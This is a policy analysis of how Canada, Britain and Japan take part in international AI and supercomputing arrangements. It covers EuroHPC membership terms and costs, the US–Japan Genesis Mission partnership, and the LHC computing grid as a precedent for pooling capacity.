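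Even the larger sites would be modest by American standards. With 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each would match the planned American machine Solstice but fall far short of New Carlisle. The sites must start operating within 18 months of signing their contracts in 2027, so some may not open until 2029.

Stan also points out that the chips will be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to help the winners get hardware. Under the January 2026 amendment, EuroHPC should rely on European suppliers, but only "as far as possible". EuroHPC can also negotiate a framework contract for AI chips that all the winners could use. This might get them better prices and earlier delivery, but it wouldn't protect them from American export controls.

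## How Britain, Canada and Japan take part in EuroHPC

Britain and Canada are participating states of EuroHPC and have votes on its governing board. Japan is not a participating state, but it cooperates through a letter of intent between EuroHPC and RIKEN, the research institute that runs the Fugaku supercomputer.

| | Britain | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Participating state since May 2024 | Participating state since 30 October 2026 | Outside partner |
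| Payment | About €2.4 billion a year for all of Horizon Europe | €99.3 million over four years for one part of it | No membership payment |
| Vote on access to existing machines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote on where new machines go | No | No | No |
| The EU's share of computing time | Open, subject to each call's rules | Open, subject to each call's rules | Only if the board admits Japanese users |

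Horizon Europe is the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027 and one of EuroHPC's main sources of money. The payments in the table cover much more than computing.

### How Canada got in

In June 2025 Canadian and EU leaders agreed to explore whether Canada could take part in the EU's AI factories, according to European Interest's *EU and Canada establish a Security and Defence Partnership*. That December, ministers promised to cooperate on large AI infrastructure and to help companies and academics get computing power, as Avaz's *Evropska unija i Kanada jačaju svoje digitalno partnerstvo* reports.

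The EU also made Canada a more concrete offer. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, wanted Canada to become EuroHPC's first "offshore" member, according to *Canada forges deals with Europe in search for new AI allies* (Osman and Hemmadi, 2025). Israel and Turkey, which are also outside the EU, already belonged, but Canada would be the first member across an ocean.

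Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had not accepted the offer to join EuroHPC by 11 December. He said his responsibility was to get Canadian researchers the most advanced computing, Osman reports. Canada had little advanced computing at home. When it joined EuroHPC at a summit in Montréal on 30 October 2026, Canada's best supercomputer ranked 95th in the world, according to Clubic.

The legal route had been open since July 2024, when Canada signed an agreement associating it with Pillar II of Horizon Europe, which pays for joint research on problems such as climate change and disease. Canadians can lead these projects and receive EU money directly, according to the European Commission's *Canada*. The agreement doesn't cover the programme's other two pillars, which include grants for individual researchers and support for start-ups.

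A protocol to that agreement (European Union, 2024) allows Canada to join research bodies created under Article 187 of the EU's treaty, including EuroHPC. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended EuroHPC's rules in January, allows any country associated with Horizon Europe to apply to join. The country must accept EuroHPC's statutes in writing, explain why it wants to join and show how its national computing strategy fits. The governing board then decides on the application.

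Canada therefore needed neither EU membership nor a new treaty on supercomputers to take part. Switzerland had broader ties to EU programmes when it rejoined as the 38th participating state. According to EuroHPC JU, it had first associated with both Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital infrastructure and skills.

### What Canada pays

Canada pays a fixed annual contribution to Pillar II and a small fee on top:

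| Year | Contribution | Fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €16.1 million | 2% | €16.4 million |
| 2025 | €21.4 million | 2.5% | €21.9 million |
| 2026 | €26.8 million | 3% | €27.6 million |
| 2027 | €32.1 million | 4% | €33.4 million |

Only a small part of Canada's payments goes to EuroHPC. Horizon Europe provides up to €1.66 billion of EuroHPC's budget, roughly 3% of what the EU spends on Pillar II. The same share of Canada's payments is about €3 million, which would buy 6 to 7.5 million GPU hours at JUPITER's cost of €0.40 to €0.50 per hour. However, much of the Horizon money pays for research projects instead of machines. Canada may also have to pay part of the costs of its own teams in EuroHPC research projects, because participating states must jointly match the EU's contribution.

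Canada's price is low because it negotiated an exception. The agreement's standard formula bases a country's contribution on the size of its economy relative to the EU's. Canada's economy is about a ninth as large, so under the formula it would owe roughly €800 million a year for Pillar II.

An automatic correction limits how much Canada can gain from this discount. If Canadian teams win more in competitive grants than Canada has paid towards them, Canada pays the difference about three years later. If they win less, Canada gets money back. For example, if Canada's whole 2026 contribution went towards competitive grants and Canadian teams won €40 million, Canada would owe another €13.2 million in 2029.

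The correction counts only money awarded as grants, so it seems to exclude computing time. A Canadian team could therefore win several million GPU hours on JUPITER without increasing what Canada pays.

The fixed amounts end in 2027, but EuroHPC continues until 2033. *EU and Canada discuss recent R&I policy developments* (era.gv.at, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Canadian and EU officials discussed the next research programme, which is due to start in 2028. Canada will probably need to associate with that programme to stay in EuroHPC on the same terms. Without another discount, the price could rise steeply shortly before Canada's own supercomputer opens.

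### What Canadians can apply for

Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply for time on the JUPITER supercomputer, BetaKit reports. They can also use EuroHPC's other supercomputers, AI factories and quantum computers, and join research projects with European teams, according to OKDIARIO's *Es oficial* (2026). They compete for the EU's share of each machine.

Canada joined 11 days after the year's last deadline for Extreme Scale Access, which provides the largest awards. If EuroHPC keeps the same timetable, Canadians will first be able to apply for one in spring 2027. A team could start within weeks on one of the small awards for testing and adapting software.

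If Canadians won 5% of the EU's half of JUPITER, they would get about 5 million GPU hours a year. The Digital Research Alliance's whole pool supplies about 14 million H100-hours, so this would increase the GPU time available to Canadian academics by more than a third. They could also run single jobs far too big for any Canadian machine.

Some Horizon research projects could still be closed to Canadians. The European Commission can ask for assurances before it admits them to projects that affect the EU's strategic assets or security. It can ask whether Europeans get equivalent access in Canada, and how Canada screens foreign takeovers of the companies involved. It can also ask Canada to promise not to restrict exports of the results to EU countries during the project and for four years afterwards. These conditions could matter for a project to design a European processor, but they don't apply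 to an ordinary award of computing time.

Either side can end the Horizon agreement with three months' notice, but projects that already have a legal commitment continue until they finish. If Canada stops paying, the EU can suspend the arrangement about six weeks after a formal reminder, without cancelling existing commitments. The agreement doesn't specify whether an award of GPU hours counts as a legal commitment. Even so, a Canadian team would have a much stronger argument for finishing its work than a British team would have had under the suspended US–UK technology deal.

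### What Canada gives in return

As one of 39 participating states, Canada has about 1.3% of the votes on who may use the EU's share of existing machines. This is more say than it has in Horizon Europe itself, where its representatives attend committees as observers and must leave the room before a vote.

Europeans get no matching right to Canadian computers. The 2024 agreement opens several Canadian research funds to EU organisations, including the New Frontiers in Research Fund and some grants for work with industry, but none of these funds offers computing time. The list is not exhaustive, and Canada and the EU could add public machines to it. According to Anews' *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future with deals on defense* (2026), the leaders promised reciprocity at the Montréal summit, but in industrial sectors where both sides have agreed to cooperate more closely.

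The EU is mainly interested in Canada's AI industry and researchers. Virkkunen told Osman and Hemmadi that the EU was building its own capacity but could not compete alone. Some companies are already combining. Cohere, a Toronto AI company in which the Canadian government is taking a stake, agreed in September 2026 to buy its German rival Aleph Alpha. A shared pool of computers could help teams like theirs work together.

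Canada might eventually contribute its planned AI supercomputer, which Solomon told BetaKit he was open to linking to the European network. EuroHPC's rules would probably have to change first. The January 2026 amendment lets EuroHPC connect national computers to its own and award time on them, but only if they are at least as powerful as one of EuroHPC's existing supercomputers and the EU country that owns them requests it. Canada's machine should easily be powerful enough, but Canada isn't in the EU. A separate agreement could get round this, and there is time to negotiate one before the machine opens.

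### Destination Earth

Canada will also contribute to Destination Earth, the European Commission's project to build a "digital twin" of the planet. The twin is a set of very detailed simulations that scientists keep consistent with observations. A city could use it to see how a heatwave or flood might develop under different conditions, and a government could use it to test plans for adapting to climate change.

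Three European organisations run the project. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts is responsible for the simulations, the satellite agency EUMETSAT for the data store, and the European Space Agency for the user platform. Canada could contribute observations, money or staff. Observations would be especially valuable because Canada covers much of the Arctic, where weather stations are sparse.

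Destination Earth's simulations need a lot of computing power, and in October 2026 EuroHPC's board endorsed the project to receive time on its supercomputers in 2027 and 2028, according to EuroHPC JU. Canada therefore gets access to the results without having to compete for supercomputer time itself. Virkkunen told BetaKit that the project was one of Europe's "most strategic data assets", so the terms for copying or reusing its data could matter as much to Canada as access to JUPITER.

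### Britain's place in the network

Britain became a EuroHPC participating state in May 2024, a few months after it associated with Horizon Europe. It pays nearly a hundred times as much per year for Horizon Europe as Canada does, mostly because it joined almost the whole programme and pays according to the size of its economy. British researchers can win most of that money back in grants, so the payment is not the price of using EuroHPC.

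Britain was not associated with the Digital Europe Programme when it joined EuroHPC, which limits what it can get. Digital Europe provides up to €2.14 billion of the EU's €4.12 billion for EuroHPC and pays for much of the hardware and related services. Calls that spend this money are generally open only to countries associated with the programme. British teams can compete for the research grants funded by Horizon, which mostly pays for research and software.

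EuroHPC's research grants often cover only about half of a team's costs, leaving its national government to pay the rest. A British university that wins one of these grants may therefore still need funding from the UK government.

Because it is outside the EU, Britain can't host a EuroHPC machine or use the January amendment to connect Isambard-AI to the network.

In October 2025 EuroHPC chose Britain to host one of its AI factory antennas. The linked AI factory abroad could be a useful second source of compute for a British start-up that has used up its 20,000 hours of Rapid Access on Britain's own machines.

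Britain needs EuroHPC less than Canada does because it already has Isambard-AI, in Bristol. JUPITER is still attractive to British scientists because it is much larger and uses the same type of chip, so a team that has outgrown Isambard-AI could move there without rewriting much of its software.

### Japan's letter of intent

According to EuroHPC JU, RIKEN and EuroHPC signed their letter of intent in mid-2025 as part of the HANAMI project. HANAMI brings together European and Japanese scientists who write research software for supercomputers in fields such as climate science, medicine and materials.

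A letter of intent usually has no legal force, and this one does not make Japan a participating state. Japanese researchers have no general right to compete for the EU's share of JUPITER. The simplest way to give HANAMI's Japanese teams time on European supercomputers would be for EuroHPC's board to admit them as an exception. The Japanese side would have to make a similar exception for European teams on Fugaku.

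Even a small exchange would make sense. Fugaku has no GPUs, while JUPITER gets nearly all its speed from them. Scientists who want a climate model to run well on both have to rewrite and test parts of it on each, which takes far less computing time than training a large AI model. Fugaku's successor will have GPUs too, so RIKEN's scientists could learn from Europeans who have already adapted their software.

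Canada's route into EuroHPC is open to every country associated with Horizon Europe. Japan could apply to become a participating state once it had an association in force, but it would have to accept EuroHPC's statutes and help pay EuroHPC's costs. Japan already has Fugaku and ABCI 3.0, so it may well prefer a few joint projects to joining.

### Can non-EU countries use the gigafactories?

Researchers in Britain are eligible to use the EU's share of each gigafactory's computing time, and those in Canada almost certainly are too. Under the January 2026 amendment, that share must be open to users in countries associated with Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme or an EU infrastructure fund. Britain clearly qualifies. Canada belongs to only one pillar of Horizon Europe, and the amendment doesn't deal with partial association. But the 2024 protocol calls Canada an "associated country",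 and Clubic reports that the gigafactories will be open to users in all participating states, including Canada.

The amendment also seems to let a non-EU participating state buy its own share of computing time. It requires "one or more Participating States" to match the EU's money, and gives each funder computing time in proportion to what it pays. On this reading, the British government could help fund a gigafactory in France and receive computing time to give to British researchers. This remains untested because only EU countries have agreed to buy time under the first call.

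British and Canadian companies can join, but not lead, the private consortia that build the sites. Japanese companies may also be able to join, because EuroHPC can sign a cooperation agreement with any non-EU country. The agreement sets out whether that country's companies may join a consortium and use the machines.

Non-EU countries have much less say over gigafactories than over JUPITER. For gigafactories, only the Commission and EU members vote on which bids win and who may use the EU's share of the computing time. Canada could therefore help set JUPITER's access rules but would have to accept the EU members' choices for a gigafactory.

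### Does this reduce dependence on the United States?

Anton Leicht, who studies technology and international affairs at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers shared computing one of the most obvious ways for middle powers to cooperate on AI in the short term. But he doesn't think it reduces their dependence on the United States yet, because American companies are building clusters that use a gigawatt of power, according to UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network*. If he is right, Canada and Europe would have to build on a much larger scale to reduce that dependence.

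He is right about total capacity. Canada's entry adds no chips to the network, so every hour that a Canadian wins on JUPITER is taken from somebody else. The 5 million GPU hours a year in the earlier example are less than 0.1% of what New Carlisle can supply.

The gigafactories are the kind of construction Leicht calls for. If all seven reached full size, they would together have about 600,000 chips, which would be about twice New Carlisle's present capacity if they were Nvidia's Blackwell chips. However, most of the public money is not yet firmly committed, and American companies will have built more by then.

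Building more would not end the dependence either, because the chips will still be American. Renda and Kyosovska (2025), in *Sanctuaries or Cathedrals*, raise the problem of Europe relying entirely or mostly on one supplier for them. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, argue that gigafactories could deepen Europe's reliance on American cloud companies. After training a model, a company has to run it for customers every day, often all over the world, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the data centres for that. Their example is DeepL, a German translation company that had made a selling point of using its own servers. In April 2026 it told customers that it would start using Amazon's as well.

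This is a serious problem for companies that sell AI worldwide, but a much smaller one for a university group that trains a model to answer a scientific question and publishes the results.

The case for joining EuroHPC is strongest for public research. A Canadian scientist who needs a very large machine can already apply to use Frontier or Aurora, but the US government could close those programmes to foreigners. JUPITER gives that scientist another option, a machine under EU law that the US government can't switch off. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla then said that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can end overnight, according to 24 Часа's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*. JUPITER could not have replaced those models, but scientists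 could have used it to run openly available ones or to train smaller models of their own.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can't match the United States or China in every part of AI and shouldn't try, but need enough capacity to keep a choice. This is a more realistic goal than full independence. By that standard, Canada's entry into EuroHPC is worthwhile, particularly at the current price. Vass Bednar, who runs a Canadian think tank on economic sovereignty, welcomed closer cooperation with Europe in 2025 but asked what else Canada was going to do.

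Canada also depends on the United States for its internet connections. About 80% of Canadian internet traffic passes through the US, according to research that BetaKit cites, so a dataset sent from Toronto to JUPITER could well cross American networks. Canada and the EU have agreed to take the first steps towards a direct transatlantic cable.

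## The US–Japan partnership under the Genesis Mission

On 4 June 2026, Japan became the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that links national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data for research using AI. Each government plans to contribute $500 million over five years, and scientists on joint projects will have access to both countries' supercomputers. The agreement is much bigger than Japan's arrangement with EuroHPC, which is only a letter of intent.

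### What the Genesis Mission is

President Trump launched the mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy (2025), which runs the programme, says the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the US Department of Energy to put its computing, data and laboratory equipment on one platform. A chemist could use the platform to generate new compounds with an AI model, simulate the best ones on a supercomputer and have a robotic laboratory make and test the most promising. The test results would then go back into the model.

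*The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) counts 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists behind the programme. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, home of the Frontier supercomputer, is adding two machines, Discovery and Lux. Argonne in Illinois, home of Aurora, is adding Solstice and Equinox. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), the American Science Cloud connects the laboratories so that scientists can find prepared datasets, train models on them and run one piece of work across several sites. The White House says the federal government's scientific datasets are the largest such collection in the world.

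The Department of Energy had until 21 August 2026 to get a first version of the platform working on at least one research problem. The department says more than 450 people have attended a hackathon to start adapting their work to the platform, so at least part of it seems to exist.

The Genesis Mission expanded beyond the Department of Energy in July 2026, when 20 federal agencies joined with over $5 billion between them and the official list of research challenges grew from 26 to 33, as reported in FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). One of the new challenges is to speed up the design of weapons components, so foreign scientists are asking to use a platform that also serves the American military.

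### The rules for outsiders

Trump's order requires the "highest standards of vetting" for everyone who uses the platform. Collaborators from outside the federal government must also follow uniform rules on cybersecurity and data, and comply with export controls, privacy law and the rules on classified information.

The order leaves most of the details to the department, which has to prepare standard agreements for sharing data and models, and decide who owns, licenses and sells inventions made under the mission. That includes inventions from experiments directed by an AI system, which are a hard case because the idea may not have come from a person.

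The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission mentions foreign partners in only one sentence, which directs the president's science adviser to identify opportunities for international collaboration "to the extent appropriate". The order creates no rights enforceable in court, and carrying it out depends on funding from Congress. Japan therefore had to negotiate its own terms.

### How Japan got in

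American and Japanese laboratories already had close ties. In April 2024 the Department of Energy signed a memorandum with Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT), and Argonne signed one on AI for science with RIKEN. ALCF's *Science that spans borders* describes a pilot exchange that resulted from the memorandum with MEXT. In early 2026, three Japanese graduate students worked at Oak Ridge and then spent five weeks at Argonne. One of them, Masahiko Gen, added his supervisor's method for simulating electrically charged surfaces to a materials program, which could help researchers study fuel cells.

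The United States and Japan set the political framework for their partnership in October 2025 by signing a Technology Prosperity Deal, a month after Britain signed its own. The deal's text, the Cabinet Office's *日本国政府とアメリカ合衆国政府との間の技術繁栄ディールについての協力に関する覚書* (2025), covers AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, and includes promoting exports of AI hardware and software.

On 26 January 2026 MEXT and the Department of Energy signed a statement of intent on AI for science, supercomputing and quantum technology. A day later RIKEN and Argonne announced a memorandum with Fujitsu and Nvidia. Officials and researchers began choosing subjects in April and had a list of 11 by May. In June the two sides signed a second statement of intent in Washington, which Japan's economy ministry (METI) also signed. The two statements were a little over four months apart, compared with 21 months for the two British–Canadian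 memoranda.

### What the two sides agreed

The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) gives most of the terms. MEXT's *日本のAI for Scienceの取組と米国の「ジェネシス・ミッション」との連携について* (2026), a briefing for a Japanese expert committee later that month, adds the clause on computing time.

| | What the governments announced | What they left open in June 2026 |
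|---|---|---|
| Money | $500 million planned from each side over five years | Votes by Congress and Japan's parliament, the Diet |
| Research | 11 joint teams from 12 US laboratories, one US research facility and 12 Japanese institutes | Exact projects and lead scientists |
| Computing time | Each side's researchers use the other's machines on the same terms as its own | Number of hours and how to apply jointly |
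| Data | No specific rules | How to handle and share important data |
| Results | No specific rules | Who owns and licenses inventions |

Some of the $1 billion is for expanding computing infrastructure, so the teams will receive less on average than the roughly $18 million a year each would get from an equal split of the whole sum. The total also includes contributions other than cash. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, said that the sums reflect computing, data, facilities and expertise, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026).

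Counting contributions in kind makes the promise easier to keep. At a rental price of about $2 per GPU hour, 10 million hours on a machine the department already owns would count as $20 million, a fifth of its $100 million for the year. The two governments would need to agree on what an hour on Fugaku is worth, because nobody rents out a closely comparable machine.

The clause on equal terms gives researchers an equal chance of getting computing time, but it doesn't reserve any hours for them. It also applies only to joint research, so a scientist in Osaka without an American partner gains nothing from it. Japanese scientists could already compete for time on Frontier and Aurora through the INCITE programme. The clause would help most if it opened the time that the department keeps for its own priorities, or the new Genesis machines, but neither government has said publicly that it does.

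### Following one team through the system

Suppose scientists at RIKEN and Argonne want to find a safer liquid for batteries. They plan to simulate thousands of candidates on Fugaku, train a model on the results using Aurora's GPUs, and have a robotic laboratory in Japan make the best ones.

The 11 teams would need time on both machines. Like British and American teams under the suspended deal, they would probably have to apply for each machine separately, unless the governments reserve a block of hours for all 11 and let a joint panel divide it.

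The Japanese members would then need accounts at Argonne. According to FedScoop, the clause on equal terms gives them the same permissions and approvals as domestic researchers. But Trump's order requires the platform to comply with American export controls, which treat foreigners differently from Americans. A battery project might pass review easily, while one on advanced chips could take months.

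Data would be harder. At the signing, Yasuyoshi Kakita, a senior MEXT official, said that the two sides were still discussing how to handle and share important data. The ministry's own rules suggest what Japan may ask for. MEXT's *「AI for Science の推進に向けた基本的な戦略方針」の推進状況について* (2026) has a checklist for research projects that use AI. Before sharing data, a team has to check:

- who is responsible for the data, on both the giving and the receiving side
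- who can open it, and whether the connection is secure
- whether the recipient could use it for another purpose
- where the recipient will store and process it
- whether somebody could reconstruct the data from a model trained on it

The team should send less data, send lower-quality data or use technical protection if it can't confirm who can access the data, what it will be used for, where it will be held and whether it can be reconstructed. Institutions or project leaders must also approve what goes to foreign partners.

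If a Japanese battery company supplied confidential measurements, Argonne could delete its copy at the end of the project, but somebody might still reconstruct some of the measurements from the model it kept. The team could avoid this by training the model in Japan, but it would then lose the use of Aurora, which was much of the reason for the partnership.

MEXT expects researchers to publish the data behind publicly funded papers, but to withhold personal data, company secrets and anything under export control. Between these lies a large grey area of data that might affect Japan's security or industrial strength, which could easily include battery measurements. In April 2026, Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party asked MEXT to clarify its rules on sending data abroad and using it to train large models, so Japan was negotiating with the United States while its policy was still unfinished.

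The American and Japanese sides would each have a reasonable claim to the patent if a model trained by American scientists on an American machine, using Japanese simulations, found a good liquid and a robot in Japan made the first sample. An older US–Japan agreement on science and technology may help settle such cases, but the team would be wise to sign its own contract before starting work.

### What has happened since June

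Both countries have spent money on AI for science since June, but it isn't clear that any of it has gone to the 11 teams. Neither government appears to have announced an award of computing time to any of them.

US funding so far is for the Genesis Mission as a whole. In March the Department of Energy invited laboratories, companies and universities to form teams and compete for $293 million. It announced the first winners, from all 50 states, on 22 July (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Another 18 projects in October brought the year's total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

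Japan's closest equivalent is ARiSE, a programme with a budget of ¥32 billion. Part of it supports interdisciplinary teams and partnerships with researchers in allied countries. JST, the agency that runs the competition, received 133 applications for this part and funded 19, according to its *AI for Science革新的研究推進事業（ARiSE）新規採択課題の決定について* (2026). JST doesn't describe the 19 projects as Genesis projects, though some may have American members. MEXT had planned about ¥200 million for each, which comes to ¥3.8 billion, or roughly $25 million at ¥150 to the dollar. Even if all 19 counted towards Japan's pledge, they would cover only a twentieth of it.

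RIKEN has made more visible progress with hardware. In July it started running Rikyu, a machine in Kobe with 1,600 of Nvidia's latest GPUs (Mynavi News, *「科学研究の産業革命」目指す 理研、AI＆量子活用へ新スパコン導入*, 2026). A second machine, Roquo, has 540 GPUs and links Fugaku to quantum computers. RIKEN installed Rikyu in March, before the partnership existed, and Roquo comes from a different Japanese programme. They still make Japan a more useful partner, because Rikyu is about seven times as fast as Fugaku at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

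### Nvidia as supplier and signatory

Nvidia supplied the GPUs for both new Japanese machines. It is developing Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT, with RIKEN and Fujitsu, and is helping to build Solstice and Equinox. In January it signed the memorandum with RIKEN, Argonne and Fujitsu on what future scientific computers should look like.

Under the memorandum, the four parties plan to design and test new kinds of computer, write shared software, automate laboratories with robots and connect quantum computers to supercomputers (RIKEN, 2026). They also plan workshops and joint work on technical standards, but RIKEN mentions no exchange of computing time.

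Laboratories have good reasons to work this closely with a supplier. If RIKEN's climate scientists need faster memory more than faster arithmetic, they have to tell the chip designers years before the machine arrives. FugakuNEXT is due in about 2030, and its detailed design is already under way. Shared software would also let a joint team move a program from Kobe to Argonne without rewriting it. Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's computing centre, told reporters in July that building one FugakuNEXT was nowhere near enough and that Japan needed standard software that runs everywhere.

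The danger is that a company helps decide what laboratories need and then sells it to them. If the shared software works best with Nvidia's chips, the laboratories will find it expensive to buy from anyone else. The four signatories promise software that is open and works across different systems. Its performance on Aurora's Intel GPUs and Frontier's AMD GPUs would be a fair test of that promise.

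Many other companies have a say in the American programme through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in February 2026. Members include Amazon's cloud business, IBM and Accenture. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium* explains that members run working groups on areas such as model testing, data standards and cloud computing. If the platform adopts the consortium's data standards, Japanese institutes may have to convert their data.

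### Will other G7 countries join?

No other G7 country appears to have joined by early December 2026. Gil said in June that he expected to announce more partners later in the year. He wanted strong US allies that share the country's commitment to democracy and scientific integrity, and said the department was not looking "to just generically sign pieces of paper". In July the department was still forming alliances with other nations, according to FedScoop's *Energy adds more AI startups to Genesis Mission Consortium*.

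All the other G7 members would meet Gil's criteria on paper, so the choice of a second partner will probably depend on politics and on what each can offer. Britain looked like the natural choice because it has the Isambard-AI supercomputer and a technology deal with the United States, but Washington suspended that deal six weeks before signing the first statement of intent with Japan.

Some countries would find Japan's terms difficult to match. Canada, for example, does not yet have a large AI supercomputer to open to Americans, and $500 million is more than half of what it is offering the builder of its first one. The Department of Energy could accept data or facilities instead of cash, as it does with Japan.

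### An uneven exchange

The partners promise equal funding and equal terms, but the American machines have far more GPUs. Frontier and Aurora have about 102,000 between them, and Solstice alone should have more than 60 times as many as Rikyu. If Japanese scientists won 1% of Aurora's time, they would get 5.6 million GPU hours a year, or 40% of what Rikyu can supply, although Rikyu's chips are newer and faster. The only Japanese machine named in the announcement is Fugaku, so American teams can be sure of a good machine for simulation but not of time on Japan's GPUs. MEXT wants to increase the shared computing power available for AI in science at least tenfold by the 2030 fiscal year, which would narrow the gap if American capacity did not grow.

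Japan also has laboratories and experimental facilities to offer. The planned projects on particle accelerators involve J-PARC, a major proton accelerator, and KEK, the national laboratory for high-energy physics. Those on robotic laboratories involve RIKEN, the University of Tokyo and the National Institute for Materials Science. American teams can already get GPU hours at home, so they may value good measurements from Japan more than extra GPU hours.

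The United States had more influence than Japan over the choice of subjects. Eight of the 11 joint challenges closely match ones on a list that the US Department of Energy drew up in February. One of the department's challenges was to predict America's water resources for energy use, and the joint version drops only the reference to America. The joint list also leaves out all seven of the department's challenges on nuclear security and deterrence. The partnership also reflects Japan's priorities. New materials, biotechnology and automated research facilities are the three main targets of ARiSE, and working groups from both countries choose the projects.

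Makoto Gonokami, RIKEN's president, argues that the partnership will strengthen Japan's independence. His *Message from President Gonokami regarding the new Japan-US strategic partnership* (2026) defines "AI sovereignty" as keeping a country's own data, scientific AI and computing infrastructure while actively participating in international projects. He hopes that Japan can contribute enough to become indispensable. His institute stands to gain from the partnership, but his argument has some merit, because a country is harder to cut off if it can withhold something its partners need.

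Eight days after the signing, a US order cut foreigners off from the newest models of Anthropic, one of the mission's company partners. Japanese users were not exempt, even though Japan was the first Genesis partner. A statement of intent would give a Japanese team little protection if Washington also cut off foreign access to the Department of Energy's supercomputers.

Funding shortfalls could also interrupt the work. Congress and the Diet vote on budgets every year, and neither has to honour a five-year plan. In July the department was asking Congress for more Genesis funding. In August MEXT decided to seek a record ¥8.8 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, 49% more than the year before, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Education Min. Eyes Record 8.7 T. Yen in FY '27 Budget*. Japan's $500 million comes to about ¥15 billion a year. MEXT's *「AI for Science」による科学研究の革新* (2026) lists ¥18 billion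 for AI-driven research in the regular 2026 budget and another ¥49 billion in a supplementary budget, so Japan can afford its share, but the cost would be significant.

If Congress refused to pay, Aurora would keep running because the department needs it for other work, but the American scientists on the joint teams could lose their funding. Their Japanese colleagues might then have no American partners to apply for computing time with, even if they were still allowed to apply. If the Diet refused, the United States would lose some valuable partners but keep its 297 domestic projects. Japan would be worse off in both cases. The governments have not announced what would happen to a team's computing time or data if either one stopped paying.

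## The computing grid for particle physics as a working precedent

Particle physicists have pooled computing power and data across borders for more than 20 years. Proton collisions in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, produce far more data than one computing centre can handle. Institutes in more than 40 countries, including every G7 member, therefore store and process the data through the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), a network that links their machines.

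Unlike EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers with pooled money, the grid buys almost nothing. Each country pays for its own machines, keeps them at home and promises part of their capacity to the physicists every year. CERN provides about 20% of the total. IN2P3 (2024), the French institute for nuclear and particle physics, puts the grid's cost at €100 million a year and names CERN, Germany, France, Italy, Britain and the United States as the main contributors. By comparison, JUPITER, a single supercomputer, costs about €83 million a year on average.

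### From the detector to a laptop

Protons cross inside a large LHC detector about 40 million times a second. Each recorded collision is about 1.6 megabytes, so keeping everything would produce 64 terabytes a second. Electronics at the detector discard most of it within about 2.5 microseconds and pass on 100,000 collisions a second. About 60,000 processor cores then spend around half a second on each collision and keep about 1,000 a second. These figures come from *Tackling next HEP computing challenges* (Crépé-Renaudin, 2026), although the detectors now keep about 4,000 a second. At 1,000 a second, an hour of running produces nearly 6 terabytes of stored data.

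CERN, the grid's "Tier-0", copies this hour of data to tape and reconstructs it, turning electrical signals into the paths and energies of particles. It then sends copies over a private network to Tier-1 centres, which provide long-term storage. There were 14 in 2025, according to WLCG (2025), and Bucharest has since opened another. Well over a hundred smaller Tier-2 sites, many at universities, do much of the simulation and analysis. The simulations calculate what the detector would have recorded if a particular theory were right, and physicists compare the results with the real collisions.

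The dataset for a typical analysis has so far been about 10 terabytes, which a physicist can handle on a laptop or a local cluster. After an upgrade due to finish around 2030, it could be 1,000 terabytes.

Users don't need an account at each site. Suppose a physicist in Toronto wants to analyse data stored in Tokyo. A certificate authority that the sites trust vouches for the physicist's identity, and the experiment confirms that the physicist is a member. The physicist submits the analysis as a job to the experiment's scheduling software. A "pilot" program from the experiment, already running in Tokyo, picks up the job when a processor is free and runs it in a sealed-off software environment called a container. The Tokyo site has agreed to trust the experiment, so it doesn't have to judge the physicist's proposal.

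According to Litmaath's *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC* (2026), users should no longer need certificates by 2028, because software will handle short-lived digital passes for them. The arrangement is much more open than Britain's AIRR, where each project applies for its own computing hours and gets its own account.

### How countries decide what to give

The grid operates under a memorandum of understanding that is no more enforceable than Britain's with Canada. Under an early draft, CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2004), the memorandum was not legally binding. But the annexes in WLCG's *Sample MoU* cover details that the British texts lack: the centres, the minimum level of service, the funding agencies and each centre's pledge. The partners can update these annexes regularly. They avoid changing the main text because that could require a long round of new signatures,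 according to Meinhard's *Collaboration Board Meeting* (2024).

The teams running the ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb experiments request processors, disk and tape a year ahead. A Computing Resources Scrutiny Group checks whether the experiments' approved physics programmes justify the requests. *Autumn 2023 Report of the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group* (Allton, Christakoglou and colleagues, 2023) names members from CERN and nine countries or regions in its author list, including every G7 country except Japan. The funding agencies then discuss the group's advice at a Resources Review Board, which meets in April and October.

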